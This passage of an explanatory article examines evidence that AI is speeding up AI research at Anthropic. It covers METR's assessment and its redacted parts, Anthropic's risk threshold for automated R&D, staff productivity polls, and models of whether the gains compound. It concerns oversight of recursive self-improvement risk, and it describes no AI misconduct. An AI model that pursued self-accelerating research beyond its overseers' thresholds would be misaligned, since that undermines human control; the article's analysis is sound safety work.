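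Other factors could make the acceleration look larger or smaller than it is. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving unusually fast on these. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look too large. But some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are.

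METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities were well above the earlier trend, is consistent with this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that it interviewed the people responsible for the advances, and that they made them without significant help from AI. A human breakthrough early in the period raises the measured growth rate for the whole year.

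METR also looked for anything that would stop progress from speeding up further, and saw no sign of significant limits over the next 12 months from algorithms, data, or chips for training or experiments. This is the most direct evidence on the dispute between Davidson and Erdil, but METR says its understanding of the limits changed several times during the assessment and that it is not confident in the conclusion.

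### Missing evidence and Anthropic's threshold

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the newsletter thezvi, the redactions included the analysis of possible limits. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

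That reason is plausible, since a method that speeds up research at one company would probably do so at others. But Anthropic's public account had understated the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

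Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read the later assessment alongside the policy and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

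### AI-written code and AI-led research

Several leading laboratories report that AI writes most of their new code, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

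Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. The increase in research need not be eightfold, but in all the models coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. This assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer programs for the same job, the gain is smaller. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

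Staff estimates are higher still, but less reliable. In March, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by a median of about 4×, gentic.news reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff who used the best internal model estimated its effect at about 12× on average in informal polls, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

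People may also confuse speed with value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

If the 12× figure were right, it would suggest a severe shortage of something other than labour. With $\sigma = 0.5$, twelve times the labour raises research effort by a factor of only 1.85, close to the acceleration that METR measured, so the polls would support Erdil. If staff overestimate their gains, as seems likely, a smaller increase in labour produced the same acceleration, and chips are less of a constraint. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a better measure of how much work AI does.

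AI does much less of the work of leading research than of writing code. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to pursue. Anthropic has compared Claude's choice of the next step in research sessions with a person's choice. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is rapid improvement, although choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project.

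Sarma and colleagues found in October that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also complain that laboratories do not systematically report how much research AI does, how much computing it directs, or how many improvements it first proposed.

### The part that automated design plays

METR's figure covers everything that improves a model, including training data, reinforcement learning tasks and faster software. Anthropic has not published how much of its progress came from new architectures or optimisers, or whether an automated search found any of them. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which remains one of the few published cases of an agent speeding up the training of the models it runs on.

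If architectures and optimisers supplied a fifth of a laboratory's progress, and agents doubled the rate at which it found them, overall progress would be 20% faster. An agent that helps every researcher write code, run experiments and find faults can easily have a larger effect, even if it never invents a design. The evidence from Anthropic is therefore much stronger for AI as a general research assistant than for automated design.

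It is also too early to tell whether the gains compound. When AI first adds a lot of research effort, progress speeds up whatever the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and only afterwards can we see whether the speed-up grows or fades. Suppose AI now does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress runs at twice its old rate, and $\beta = 1$. After one more doubling of software quality, the pace would fall to 1.6 times the old rate if $\lambda$ is 0.7, and rise to 2.5 times if $\lambda$ is 1.3. Both figures lie inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a second measurement with the same uncertainty could not reliably distinguish them.
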